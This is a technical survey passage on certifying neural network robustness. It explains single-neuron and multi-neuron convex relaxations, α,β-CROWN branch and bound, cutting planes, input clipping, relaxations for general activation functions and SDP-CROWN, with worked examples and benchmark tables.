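Solving the program optimally helps, but most of the gap remains. For about 13% of the test images in the first row, the exact solver proves the network robust and the triangle program cannot. The exception is the network trained against the dual bound, for which the program's result is less than three percentage points from the true value. The barrier therefore matters much less to someone who can choose how to train the network than to someone who has to verify an existing one.

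Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest certifiable radius on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks and, for MNIST, fully connected ones with up to nine hidden layers of 500 neurons. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which an attack succeeded. For the largest fully connected network, after adversarial training, the greedy dual certified an average radius of 0.021 and the optimal solution certified 0.029, while the attack succeeded at 0.129. Some of the gap between 0.029 and 0.129 may come from weakness in the attack, since the exact radii for these networks are unknown.

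### Two neurons at once

The small network from the CROWN section shows where the loss comes from. Its margin is 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), with z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle program gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, the same as CROWN. This bound depends only on the chords, which limit the two ReLU outputs from above. It doesn't use the lower lines, so adjusting α doesn't change it.

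Now write each ReLU as 0.5z + 0.5|z|. The chord amounts to replacing |z| with its largest value, 2, and the program does this for both neurons. But |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so |z1| + |z2| never exceeds 2. That gives one inequality about both neurons:

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 0.5(z1 + z2) + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2

The margin is then at least 0.5, which is the true minimum, and the property holds.

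The joint convex hull of the two neurons is the smallest convex set that contains every combination of z1, z2 and the two outputs that the network can produce. Every point in it satisfies this inequality, while the two triangles allow points that violate it. The joint hull is tighter because it uses the fact that z1 and z2 cannot both be far from zero. If they could take any pair of values between −2 and 2, it would be no tighter than the two triangles together.

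For a network with one hidden layer, the joint hull of the whole layer gives the exact margin, because the margin is linear in the neurons' outputs. But computing the hull of k neurons means covering up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive neurons, so practical methods work with small groups. A layer with 100 unstable neurons still has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to choose from.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) names k-ReLU as the first multi-neuron relaxation. Singh and colleagues, who had also designed DeepPoly, proposed it in 2019. It takes up to k unstable neurons from a layer and adds inequalities that link their inputs and outputs. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) speeds up the convex hull computation by breaking it into lower-dimensional pieces and solving those approximately.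 It uses the time saved to cover more groups of neurons, and it also handles activations other than the ReLU. PRIMA still serves as a baseline. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026), which encodes the exact problem with fewer binary variables, reports a higher success rate than PRIMA in 44.6% less time.

### What joint relaxations can express

The 2019 results don't limit these methods. By "optimal", Salman and colleagues mean the best relaxation that gives each pre-activation its own independent range. Their equality between the program and its duals, and the gaps they measured, apply only to that case. They list possible ways past the barrier, including relaxations that treat several neurons together, such as semidefinite ones, and splitting unstable neurons into cases.

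In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader and colleagues (2023) study which functions a relaxation can handle exactly if one may choose the network that computes them. With a single input, multi-neuron relaxations can handle every continuous piecewise-linear function exactly using one layer. With two inputs, single-neuron relaxation fails even for the larger of two numbers, because no ReLU network that computes it has exact triangle bounds.

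The obvious network for this function is ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, its output never exceeds 1, but the chord gives an upper bound of 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5 + x2, which reaches 1.5. k-ReLU does not improve this bound, because it links only unstable neurons and the layer has just one. Adding the inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which links the ReLU to x2, lowers the bound to exactly 1. Mao and colleagues show that a stronger relaxation, which allows such links, exactly bounds the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1, without needing larger groups as the number of inputs grows.

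They also prove that a verifier would still be incomplete, with an error that could be arbitrarily large, even if it could use unlimited computation to find the exact joint hull of every layer. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first ReLU layer with outputs u1 and u2. The reachable pairs fill a small triangle at the origin with a spike along each axis, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 on every reachable pair. Any convex set that contains the tips of both spikes also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the function is 0. Later layers cannot remove that point, because their constraints add no information about which pairs the first layer can reach. The verifier's lower bound is therefore at most 0.

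Relaxing any fixed number of layers together doesn't remove this limit, and the theorem extends to sigmoid and tanh networks. But Mao and colleagues found two ways to make joint relaxations complete. One adds a polynomial number of specially designed ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged, which cannot work for single-neuron relaxations. The other divides the input set into convex pieces, and joint relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones. These theorems concern precision, not running time. Exact verification is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, some step, perhaps computing the hulls, must take more than polynomial time in the worst case.

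### Joint bounds for a few chosen neurons

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, try a compromise, which is to relax two or three neurons jointly and leave the rest alone. They built it into Marabou, a complete verifier that descends from Reluplex. The procedure runs once, before Marabou begins to split the problem:

1. Compute ordinary bounds with DeepPoly, and stop if they already settle the question.
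2. Score the unstable neurons with a rule adapted from branch and bound, where such rules pick the next neuron to split. Take the layer with the highest total score and its d best neurons.
3. Write down joint inequalities in which each chosen neuron has coefficient −1, 0 or 1 and at least two coefficients are not zero. There are 3^d − 2d − 1 such combinations: 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Shmuel and Katz stop at three.
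4. Find a valid constant for each inequality. To tighten it, treat every combination of active and inactive neurons separately and keep the weakest result.
5. Add the inequalities to a linear program, tighten the limits of all neurons, and repeat up to ten times.

For the two-ReLU network above, one candidate in step 4 is (ReLU(z1) − 0.5z1) + (ReLU(z2) − 0.5z2) ≤ t. The left side equals x1, x2, −x2 or −x1, depending on which ReLUs are active. None of these exceeds 1, so t = 1 is valid and gives the inequality that closed the gap.

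Shmuel and Katz tested the method on 344 robustness queries, each limited to 235 minutes, for six fully connected MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. They compared it with Marabou's usual DeepPoly bounds and with their own variant, which generates joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons.

| Initial bounds in Marabou | Queries solved, of 344 | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
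| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint bounds for two or three chosen neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Most of the improvement comes from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On a network that mixes ReLU, sign and maximum operations, the method solved 18 of 36 queries, the same as DeepPoly alone. The variant with joint bounds nearly everywhere usually ran out of time, but it solved all 36 queries on the network with multiplications and a softmax, where the selective method solved 29. Many easy queries that DeepPoly alone would have solved took longer with the joint bounds.

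Each method's average covers only the queries that method solved, so the averages aren't directly comparable. Shmuel and Katz also leave comparisons with PRIMA, k-ReLU and β-CROWN to future work. The results show that a few joint inequalities can help Marabou a lot, but not yet that adding them makes Marabou better than the strongest verifiers.

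## α,β-CROWN: optimized bounds combined with branch and bound

Splitting a verification problem into cases is another way to overcome the limit on single-neuron relaxations. Each relaxation can stay as simple as CROWN's because it only has to be tight enough within its own case. α,β-CROWN is the leading verifier of this kind, and Ladner and colleagues list it as the winner of the 2026 competition. Huan Zhang, CROWN's first author, co-leads the team that develops it. As it runs, the verifier adjusts the slopes of the lower lines, called α, and multipliers that account for the splits, called β.

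### Tuning the slopes

Every lower slope α between 0 and 1 is sound, so a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best bound on the property being verified. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this by gradient ascent, a technique that Xu and some of the same researchers had introduced as α-CROWN. The verifier runs the backward pass, differentiates the final bound with respect to every slope, and moves each slope slightly in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope falls outside [0, 1], the verifier resets it to the nearest endpoint. Wang and colleagues repeat this process 20 times.

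For the expression ReLU(z1) − 0.5z1 with z1 between −2 and 2, CROWN's slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −1. With slope α, the lower line is (α − 0.5)z1, whose minimum is −2|α − 0.5|. Starting from α = 1, each decrease of 0.1 raises the bound by 0.2, so five steps reach the true minimum of 0. The verifier can stop at any step because the intermediate values, such as −0.8 and −0.6, are also valid bounds.

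The bounds on hidden neurons also come from backward passes, and each pass has its own slopes to tune. For L layers of d neurons, there are on the order of L²d² slopes. Wang and colleagues use the same slopes for all neurons in a layer, which divides the number by d. Tighter bounds on hidden neurons give tighter chords, so the final bound can be tighter than the one from a linear program that uses the triangle relaxation with fixed hidden-neuron bounds.

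The two-ReLU network from the earlier sections has margin 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Tuning does not improve its bound of −0.5.

### Splitting a neuron

The verifier splits an unstable ReLU into two cases by the sign of its input z. In the active case, z ≥ 0 and the ReLU equals z, while in the inactive case, z < 0 and the ReLU equals 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so neither needs a chord for that neuron. The property holds if it holds in both cases. Branch and bound computes a lower bound for each case, discards the cases with a positive bound and splits the others again.

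For the example network, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the search runs as follows:

| Case | Affine lower bound on the margin | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
| z1 < 0 | 1.5 − 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 < 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 |

The first split proves the property in the inactive case but leaves the bound at −0.5 in the active case, because the chord for z2 is still too loose at (1, 1). Splitting z2 within the active case raises the bound to 0.5 in both halves. The three resulting cases cover the whole input set, so the property holds.

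### Carrying the split into the backward pass

Every minimum in that table is over the full square of inputs, although each case covers only part of it. This does no harm here, but it can make the bound worse after a split than before. Suppose the margin were 0.5 + ReLU(z1). Its true minimum is 0.5, and a lower line with slope 0 proves this without any split. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the margin becomes 0.5 + z1, and its minimum over the square is −1.5, at (−1, −1). That point is outside the case, because z1 = −2 there.

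A linear program can include z1 ≥ 0 as a constraint, but solving one for every case is slow. β-CROWN uses a multiplier β ≥ 0 instead. When z1 ≥ 0, −βz1 is never positive, so adding it to a lower bound leaves a valid lower bound. The margin is then at least 0.5 + (1 − β)z1, whose minimum over the square is 0.5 − 2|1 − β|. Raising β from 0 to 1 improves this minimum from −1.5, which is useless, to the exact answer of 0.5.

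In the backward pass, this takes one extra operation per split neuron. After the activation step, the verifier subtracts β_i from the coefficient of z_i if the case says z_i ≥ 0, and adds β_i if the case says z_i < 0. Everything else stays the same. For a norm ball of radius ε around x0, Wang and colleagues prove that within the case

margin ≥ a·x0 + c + β·(Pᵀx0 + r) − ε‖a + Pβ‖_q, for every β ≥ 0

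The term a·x + c is the affine bound that CROWN would compute with the same lines and no multipliers. Each column of P, with the matching entry of r, expresses one split constraint in terms of the input. In the small example, a = (1, 1), c = 0.5, P is the single column (−1, −1) and r = 0.

The verifier tunes α and β together by gradient ascent, and the bound is again sound at every step. If the bounds on the hidden neurons are held fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as the triangle linear program with the split constraints included, so β-CROWN can match that program's precision without an LP solver.

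### Why the search is complete

With N unstable neurons, there are at most 2^N cases in which every neuron has a fixed state. The network is affine in each case, so no relaxation is needed and only β remains to be optimized. The bound is concave in β, so gradient ascent with a suitable step size converges to the exact minimum of the margin over that case. If the minimum is positive in every case, the property holds. Otherwise, a point that attains a non-positive minimum is a counterexample.

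Some combinations of neuron states are impossible, and the verifier must detect them. Suppose the network had a third neuron z3 = x1 + x2 − 1. No input satisfies both z1 < 0 and z3 ≥ 0. Giving both constraints the same multiplier β adds βz1 − βz3 = β to the bound. The bound then grows without limit as β increases, which shows that the case is empty. Plain CROWN cannot detect such contradictions. The earlier verifier by Xu and colleagues split neurons but left the resulting constraints out of its bounds, so it needed a linear programming solver to be complete.

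In practice, as Wang and colleagues note, runs usually finish or time out long before every neuron has a fixed state.

### Thousands of cases at once

The backward pass consists of matrix products, and a GPU can carry out the same products for many cases in parallel. The main loop is short:

1. Take a batch of unproved cases from the list.
2. Choose one unstable neuron in each case and split it.
3. Bound all the new cases together, tuning α and β.
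4. Discard the cases with positive bounds and put the rest back.

The loop also runs the network on the inputs that minimise the bounds, since one of them may be a counterexample. On a GPU with 24 GB of memory, Wang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 for small convolutional networks and only 8 for a residual network.

To reduce the computation per case, α,β-CROWN computes the bounds on hidden neurons once, before the first split, and afterwards updates only those of the neuron being split. The resulting bounds are looser than they could be, but the search gets through far more cases. The table shows the effect on 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a time limit of one hour per property.

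| Bounding method | Rule for choosing the neuron | Average time | Average number of splits | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming solver | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The solver performs fewer than 0.5 splits per second and β-CROWN more than 2,000, although the solver's figures were measured on other researchers' hardware. The last row shows how the choice of neuron affects the number of splits. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound. FSB takes the best few candidates from such an estimate and computes actual bounds for them, which here cuts the number of splits by more than half.

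Wang and colleagues also used β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier by stopping the search early. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at L_infinity radius 0.3, plain CROWN certified 1.0% of 200 test images and PRIMA, with its joint relaxations, certified 44.5%. β-CROWN, which splits the problem into many cases and bounds each one quickly, certified 70.5%. Attacks show that no sound verifier could certify more than 76.5%. β-CROWN took 21 seconds per image, compared with 136 for PRIMA.

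### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also divide the input set by halving the range of one input. Each half is again a box, so CROWN applies unchanged and needs no multipliers, and every limit in the network can tighten. For the example network, cutting the range of x1 into [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] gives lower bounds of 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1. This proves the property with three cases, the same number that neuron splitting needed. Thinner slices bring the smallest bound closer to the true 0.5 without reaching it, because the neurons that remain unstable still need chords, whereas splitting a neuron removes its chord completely.

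In input splitting, cutting each of d input ranges into k parts gives k^d boxes. The aircraft collision networks have five inputs, so ten parts per input make 100,000 boxes, which a GPU can handle easily. For a 28-by-28 image whose pixels all vary, even one cut per pixel makes 2^784 boxes. The worst case for neuron splitting depends instead on the number of unstable neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 2^U cases for U unstable ReLUs, so making ten of them stable divides the worst case by 1,024.

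Splitting inputs therefore takes little computation when few quantities vary, and splitting neurons takes little when few neurons are unstable. PyRAT, a French verifier, similarly splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A rotation angle is a single input, so cutting its range into a hundred slices creates only a hundred cases. However, the hardness result of Bournez and colleagues still applies, and some networks with one input will need an enormous number of slices.

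### Cutting planes

Splitting multiplies the number of cases, so tightening the bound first can save a lot of computation. One way to tighten it is to add a cutting plane, a linear inequality that every actual behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. The joint inequality from the previous section, ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 0.5(z1 + z2) + 1, is a cutting plane, and adding it means the example needs no split.

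GCP-CROWN adds such inequalities to the backward pass, each with its own multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for split constraints. It can take them from a mixed-integer solver, which encodes the state of each unstable ReLU as a binary variable. BICCOS derives its inequalities from the branch-and-bound search. Once the verifier has proved a case, no counterexample can have the combination of neuron states that defines it, so an inequality can exclude that combination from the rest of the search.

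How much GCP-CROWN and BICCOS improve on β-CROWN depends on the network. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, β-CROWN alone certified 42.0% of images for one CIFAR-10 network, GCP-CROWN 47.5% and BICCOS 48.0%. For the MNIST network above, the figures were 71.0%, 71.5% and 76.0%, so nearly all the improvement came from BICCOS.

### Clipping away what is already proved

A bound that is too loose to prove the property over a whole case may still prove it over part of that case. The first bound for the example network, margin ≥ 0.5 − x1, is too loose over the full square but proves the property wherever x1 is below 0.5. Only the strip with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remains, and running CROWN again on that strip gives a lower bound of 0.1, which completes the proof without a split.

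Clip-and-Verify, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, reuses linear bounds to narrow the set of inputs left to check. When the search splits inputs, the margin bound that failed to prove the property still identifies which region remains open. When it splits neurons, the constraint z ≥ 0 implies that the affine upper bound on z is also at least 0, which also restricts the inputs. The verifier has already computed these inequalities, so obtaining them takes no extra computation.

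Zhou and colleagues use them in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that still contains the open region, then re-evaluates the hidden neurons' stored linear bounds on the smaller box. They estimate that this takes 0.3 seconds per case for a network with three hidden layers, compared with 10 seconds for running the backward passes again. Complete clipping minimises a hidden neuron's linear bound over the exact open region. With one inequality, the verifier finds the exact best value of a single multiplier by sorting the points where the slope of the bound changes.

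On a benchmark of neural controllers for physical systems, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The total time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each case took longer. The verifier verified the same 40 properties with and without complete clipping. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping roughly halved the number of cases but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping, which does less work per case, was faster than no clipping on both benchmarks.

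### Branching on sines, products and sigmoids

A ReLU has an obvious split point at 0 and is linear on each side of it. Most other nonlinear functions have no obvious split point and remain nonlinear after a split. Splitting tanh at 0 separates its convex part from its concave part, but each part is still curved and needs both a lower and an upper linear bound. For a product of two inputs, the verifier can split the range of either input.

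*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended α,β-CROWN to general nonlinear functions under the name GenBaB. Before verification, for each function and each pair of input limits on a fine grid, GenBaB finds the split point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines of the two parts, and stores that point in a table. During verification, it only looks up the nearest entry.

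To choose which neuron to branch on, GenBaB estimates the final bound that would result from branching on each candidate. It recomputes the relaxation next to that neuron, then uses the linear bounds saved during the first pass to propagate directly to the input. When one value feeds several functions, as often happens in an LSTM, the estimate includes the effect on all of them.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on several networks, including a CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations, at L_infinity radius 1/255. They kept 100 instances that plain CROWN had failed to verify and for which an attack had found no counterexample. Tuned linear bounds without splitting verified 4 of them, and GenBaB verified 60. Most of the improvement came from the new rule for choosing which neuron to split. With splits at the midpoint, an older rule verified 9 instances and the new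 rule verified 56. The table of split points added the last 4. On two LSTMs for CIFAR-10, the gains were much smaller, from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14 instances out of 100.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because splitting every ReLU makes the network affine in each subproblem. This guarantee does not automatically extend to networks with functions such as sine or sigmoid, which remain nonlinear after any finite number of splits.

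### Tunable bounds for general functions

Gradient ascent on α works because every allowed value of α gives a sound linear lower bound on the ReLU. Other functions need their own families of sound bounds. This matters for image transformations because rotations involve sines and cosines, and resampling the pixels can introduce products.

For products, Shi and colleagues start from two lower planes that are equally good by area. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, these are

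xy ≥ −x − y − 1 and xy ≥ x + y − 1

Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid lower plane, so the optimiser can tune the weight. Each plane alone falls to −3 at one corner of the square, but their equal average is the constant −1, the true minimum of the product. For sines, Shi and colleagues use a chord where it is valid and otherwise a tangent line whose point of contact the optimiser can move.

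Deriving such a family by hand for every new function is laborious. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replace the derivations with one recipe, called SLiR. Choose any slope m, then shift the line until it lies above the function f over the whole range:

b(m) = maximum of f(x) − mx for x between l and u

The line mx + b(m) is a sound upper bound for every m, and replacing the maximum in b(m) with a minimum gives a sound lower bound. The optimiser can change the slope m freely because recomputing the shift at each step keeps the bounds sound.

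The maximum lies at an end of the range or at a point where the derivative of f equals m, so a few evaluations are enough to find it if those points have a formula. For tanh, they satisfy tanh x = ±√(1 − m), for m between 0 and 1. With the range from −1 to 2 and slope 0.5, the candidates are the two ends and x = ±0.88. Comparing tanh x − 0.5x at these points shows that tanh x stays between 0.5x − 0.27 and 0.5x + 0.27. For the sigmoid, the points satisfy σ(x) = ½ ± √(¼ − m).

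Functions such as GELU, an activation common in language models, have no such formula. For these, SLiR encloses the function once between two piecewise linear curves, using a known bound on its slope. Each later shift requires checking only the segment endpoints.

Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods. It also handles a set of functions in 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN. The recipe covers only functions of one variable, so a product of two varying quantities still needs its pair of planes.

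## SDP-CROWN: relaxations for Euclidean balls

CROWN bounds the ReLUs with lines that must hold for every combination of values within the neurons' separate ranges. When the inputs form an L_2 ball, many of these combinations cannot occur. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen et al., 2025) found that linear-bound verifiers lose so much precision by covering the impossible combinations that branch and bound often cannot recover it. Its solution uses ideas from semidefinite programming, a slower kind of relaxation that bounds many neurons jointly. L_2 balls also matter beyond pixel noise, since researchers often describe changes in an image's content as an L_2 ball of inputs to an image generator.

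### How much of its box a ball fills

The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball of radius ρ has corners at distance √n·ρ from the centre. For a 28-by-28 digit image, that distance is 28 times the ball's radius.

CROWN uses the ball itself in its dual-norm steps, but the lines it uses to bound activations must hold over a whole box of pre-activations, which makes the constant in the bound worse. Chiu and colleagues show that this can loosen the bound by a factor of up to √n.

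The example network has z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and margin 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). On a ball of radius 1 around the origin its true minimum margin is 0.5 in all three norms, but CROWN's bound varies:

| Ball | Reachable pairs (z1, z2) | Share of the enclosing box | CROWN's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | square with corners (±1, ±1) | 100% | 0.5 |
| L_2 | disc of radius √2 | 79% | 0.09 |
| L_infinity | diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2) | 50% | −0.5 |

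CROWN is exact when the reachable pairs fill the box. On the L_2 ball, its two chords together allow the point (√2, √2), which lies outside the disc because it is at distance 2 from the origin.

The norm's effect on precision therefore depends on the shape of the ball after the weights are applied. Chiu and colleagues treat L_infinity as the favourable case, because that ball is already a box and each input varies independently. But this advantage can disappear after one layer. In the example, the weights rotate the square of inputs by 45 degrees, and L_infinity gives the least precise result.

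### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of the ReLU. An output h equals ReLU(z) precisely when

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0

The last condition says that h is either 0 or z. An input range l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written with a square, as x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. The verification problem then contains only linear terms and products of two variables, and the relaxation deals with the products in three steps:

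1. Put the number 1, all inputs and all ReLU outputs into one vector v, and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains every pairwise product.
2. Treat the entries of P as the variables. Each quadratic condition is now linear in them.
3. A matrix has the form vvᵀ exactly when it has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀPw is never negative for any vector w. The rank condition is not convex, so drop it and keep the other.

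Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, explains geometrically what the third step allows. Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between vectors. The relaxation in effect replaces each number in the network with a vector whose component along a fixed unit vector e is that number. The vectors describe a real run of the network if they all lie along e, and otherwise a point that exists only in the relaxation.

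With this picture, the example can be solved by hand. For vectors, the condition h(h − z) = 0 means that 2h − z has the same length as z, so the two outputs sum to at most x1 + ½(‖z1‖ + ‖z2‖). Since z1 and z2 are the sum and difference of the input vectors, ‖z1‖² + ‖z2‖² = 2(‖x1‖² + ‖x2‖²), which is at most 2 on the L_2 ball. Then ‖z1‖ + ‖z2‖ ≤ 2, the outputs sum to at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5, the exact answer. On the L_infinity ball, ‖z1‖² + ‖z2‖² can reach 4, and the bound on the margin is 2.5 − 1 − √2 ≈ 0.09. This bound is not exact, but it is positive and so proves the property, which the triangle program's bound of −0.5 did not.

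Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the same pair of neurons. With the inputs fixed, the triangles let each output vary independently, while the semidefinite program restricts the two jointly. For a single ReLU, the triangle is tighter. If the input z ranges from −1 to 3, then at z = 0 the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75 and the semidefinite relaxation up to 0.87. A program can include both sets of constraints.

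Zhang considers a modified problem in which the attacker aims for outputs near a chosen target, and proves that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions. For the ordinary margin, the relaxation can be loose even with one hidden layer, as the 0.09 above shows. Zhang finds that it is usually loose with several hidden layers.

The main obstacle is computation, because the matrix has a row and a column for every neuron. A network with 10,000 neurons gives 100 million entries, and standard solvers' time per iteration grows with the cube of the number of rows. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reduced the memory required, but Chiu and colleagues still put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration.

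### One extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN keeps CROWN's backward pass and applies the semidefinite relaxation to one layer at a time. Suppose the pass has reached a layer where it needs an affine lower bound on c·ReLU(z), and the pre-activations z lie in an L_2 ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ. CROWN supplies the slopes g. SDP-CROWN keeps them and computes a new constant:

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ]

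where φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0), all norms are L_2, and λ is any positive number.

Chiu and colleagues derive this from the dual of the semidefinite program. Only the ball constraint connects the neurons within a layer, so the large matrix splits into a 3-by-3 matrix for each neuron, and the dual has a closed form. A more elementary argument gives the same formula. Inside the ball, ρ² − ‖z − ẑ‖² is never negative, so subtracting λ/2 times it from c·ReLU(z) − g·z never increases the value. The result is a sum of one-variable functions, each quadratic on either side of zero, and minimising them separately gives the constant. λ is a multiplier for the ball constraint, as β is for a split, and the verifier tunes λ together with the α slopes.

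The gain is easiest to see for a ball centred at zero, where the best λ gives the constant −ρ‖φ‖_2, while CROWN's constant for the enclosing box is −ρ‖φ‖_1. The L_1 norm of a vector with n entries can be up to √n times its L_2 norm, which explains the factor √n.

In the example, c = (−1, −1), g = (−0.5, −0.5) and ρ = √2. CROWN's constant is −√2 ≈ −1.41, and SDP-CROWN's is −1, reached at λ = 0.5. The larger constant raises the lower bound on the margin from 0.09 to the exact minimum, 0.5. A worse choice, such as λ = 1, gives a constant of −1.25 and a bound of 0.25, which still proves that the margin is positive.

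SDP-CROWN also needs a ball at each deeper layer. It computes the radius by multiplying the input radius by the spectral norm of each weight matrix up to that layer. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product of these norms over all layers is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the maximum change in output per unit change in input. If this product is large, the balls soon become too big to be useful.

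### Results on networks trained for a small Lipschitz constant

Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained nine networks to keep the product small and tested each on 200 images. The table gives certified accuracy for four of them. The "Lipschitz product" column gives the results of a simple certificate, which subtracts the largest change in margin that the product allows from the margin at the original image.

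| Network | L_2 radius | α-CROWN | Best method with branch and bound | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN | Limit set by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 1.5% | 41% | 29% | 32.5% | 54% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 0% | 19.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 0% | 3% | 33% | 49.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

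SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on the last network, which has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. A full semidefinite solver certified 53% of the images on the fully connected network, almost all of those that the attacks failed to break, but it needed 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

The Lipschitz product alone beats every branch-and-bound method on eight of the nine networks. This result depends as much on the networks as on the verifiers, since training had made the networks easy to certify with this kind of bound. The training constraint also lowered accuracy. The small convolutional MNIST network classifies 87.5% of digits correctly, compared with 98.5% for the same architecture trained without the constraint.

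### Keeping the true shape of the layer

In November 2026 some of the same researchers published a version for ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It separates two sources of looseness. Geometric loss arises when the verifier encloses the pre-activations in a set that is too large, and functional loss arises when the affine function is not the best one for that set.

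α-CROWN has no functional loss, because its lines are optimal for a box, but the box itself can be far too large. The original SDP-CROWN intersects the box with a ball or an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. A weight matrix usually produces a tilted ellipsoid instead. Take z1 = x1 + 0.1x2 and z2 = x1 − 0.1x2 on the unit disc. The reachable pairs form a thin ellipse along the diagonal, with half-lengths 1.41 and 0.14. The enclosing ball has radius 1.41, so it is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. The original method also has functional loss when the ball is not centred at zero, since it inherits its slopes from α-CROWN.

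The new version adds the constraint that z = Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. For an L_2 input ball, this constraint describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. The optimiser can also set the slopes g freely.

The added constraint makes the bound harder to compute. In its simplest form, the bound contains the term −½σ, where σ must be at least the largest eigenvalue of

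M = D Wᵀ Λ W D

Here D holds the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes and Λ holds one multiplier per neuron. Enforcing this condition exactly would mean solving a large, dense semidefinite program at every step. The original SDP-CROWN used the spectral norm of WD and the largest multiplier instead, which discards most of the information about direction. The new version uses scaled diagonal dominance. For any positive numbers l_i,

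largest eigenvalue of M ≤ max over i of [M_ii + Σ_{j≠i} (l_j/l_i)|M_ij|]

The matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1) has largest eigenvalue 4.30. The formula gives 5 with l = (1, 1) and 4.33 with l = (1, 0.3). Every choice of l is sound, so the optimiser can tune it along with its other variables. For convolutional layers, the sum has few terms because two inputs interact in M only if some convolution window covers both. With 4-by-4 windows, each input position interacts with at most a 7-by-7 neighbourhood.

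Chiu, Zhang and colleagues tested five networks trained without Lipschitz regularization. The products of their spectral norms range from 325 to 1,132, compared with 0.8 to 5.1 for the nine earlier networks.

| Network | L_2 radius | BICCOS | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | With branch and bound | Limit set by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 30.5% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
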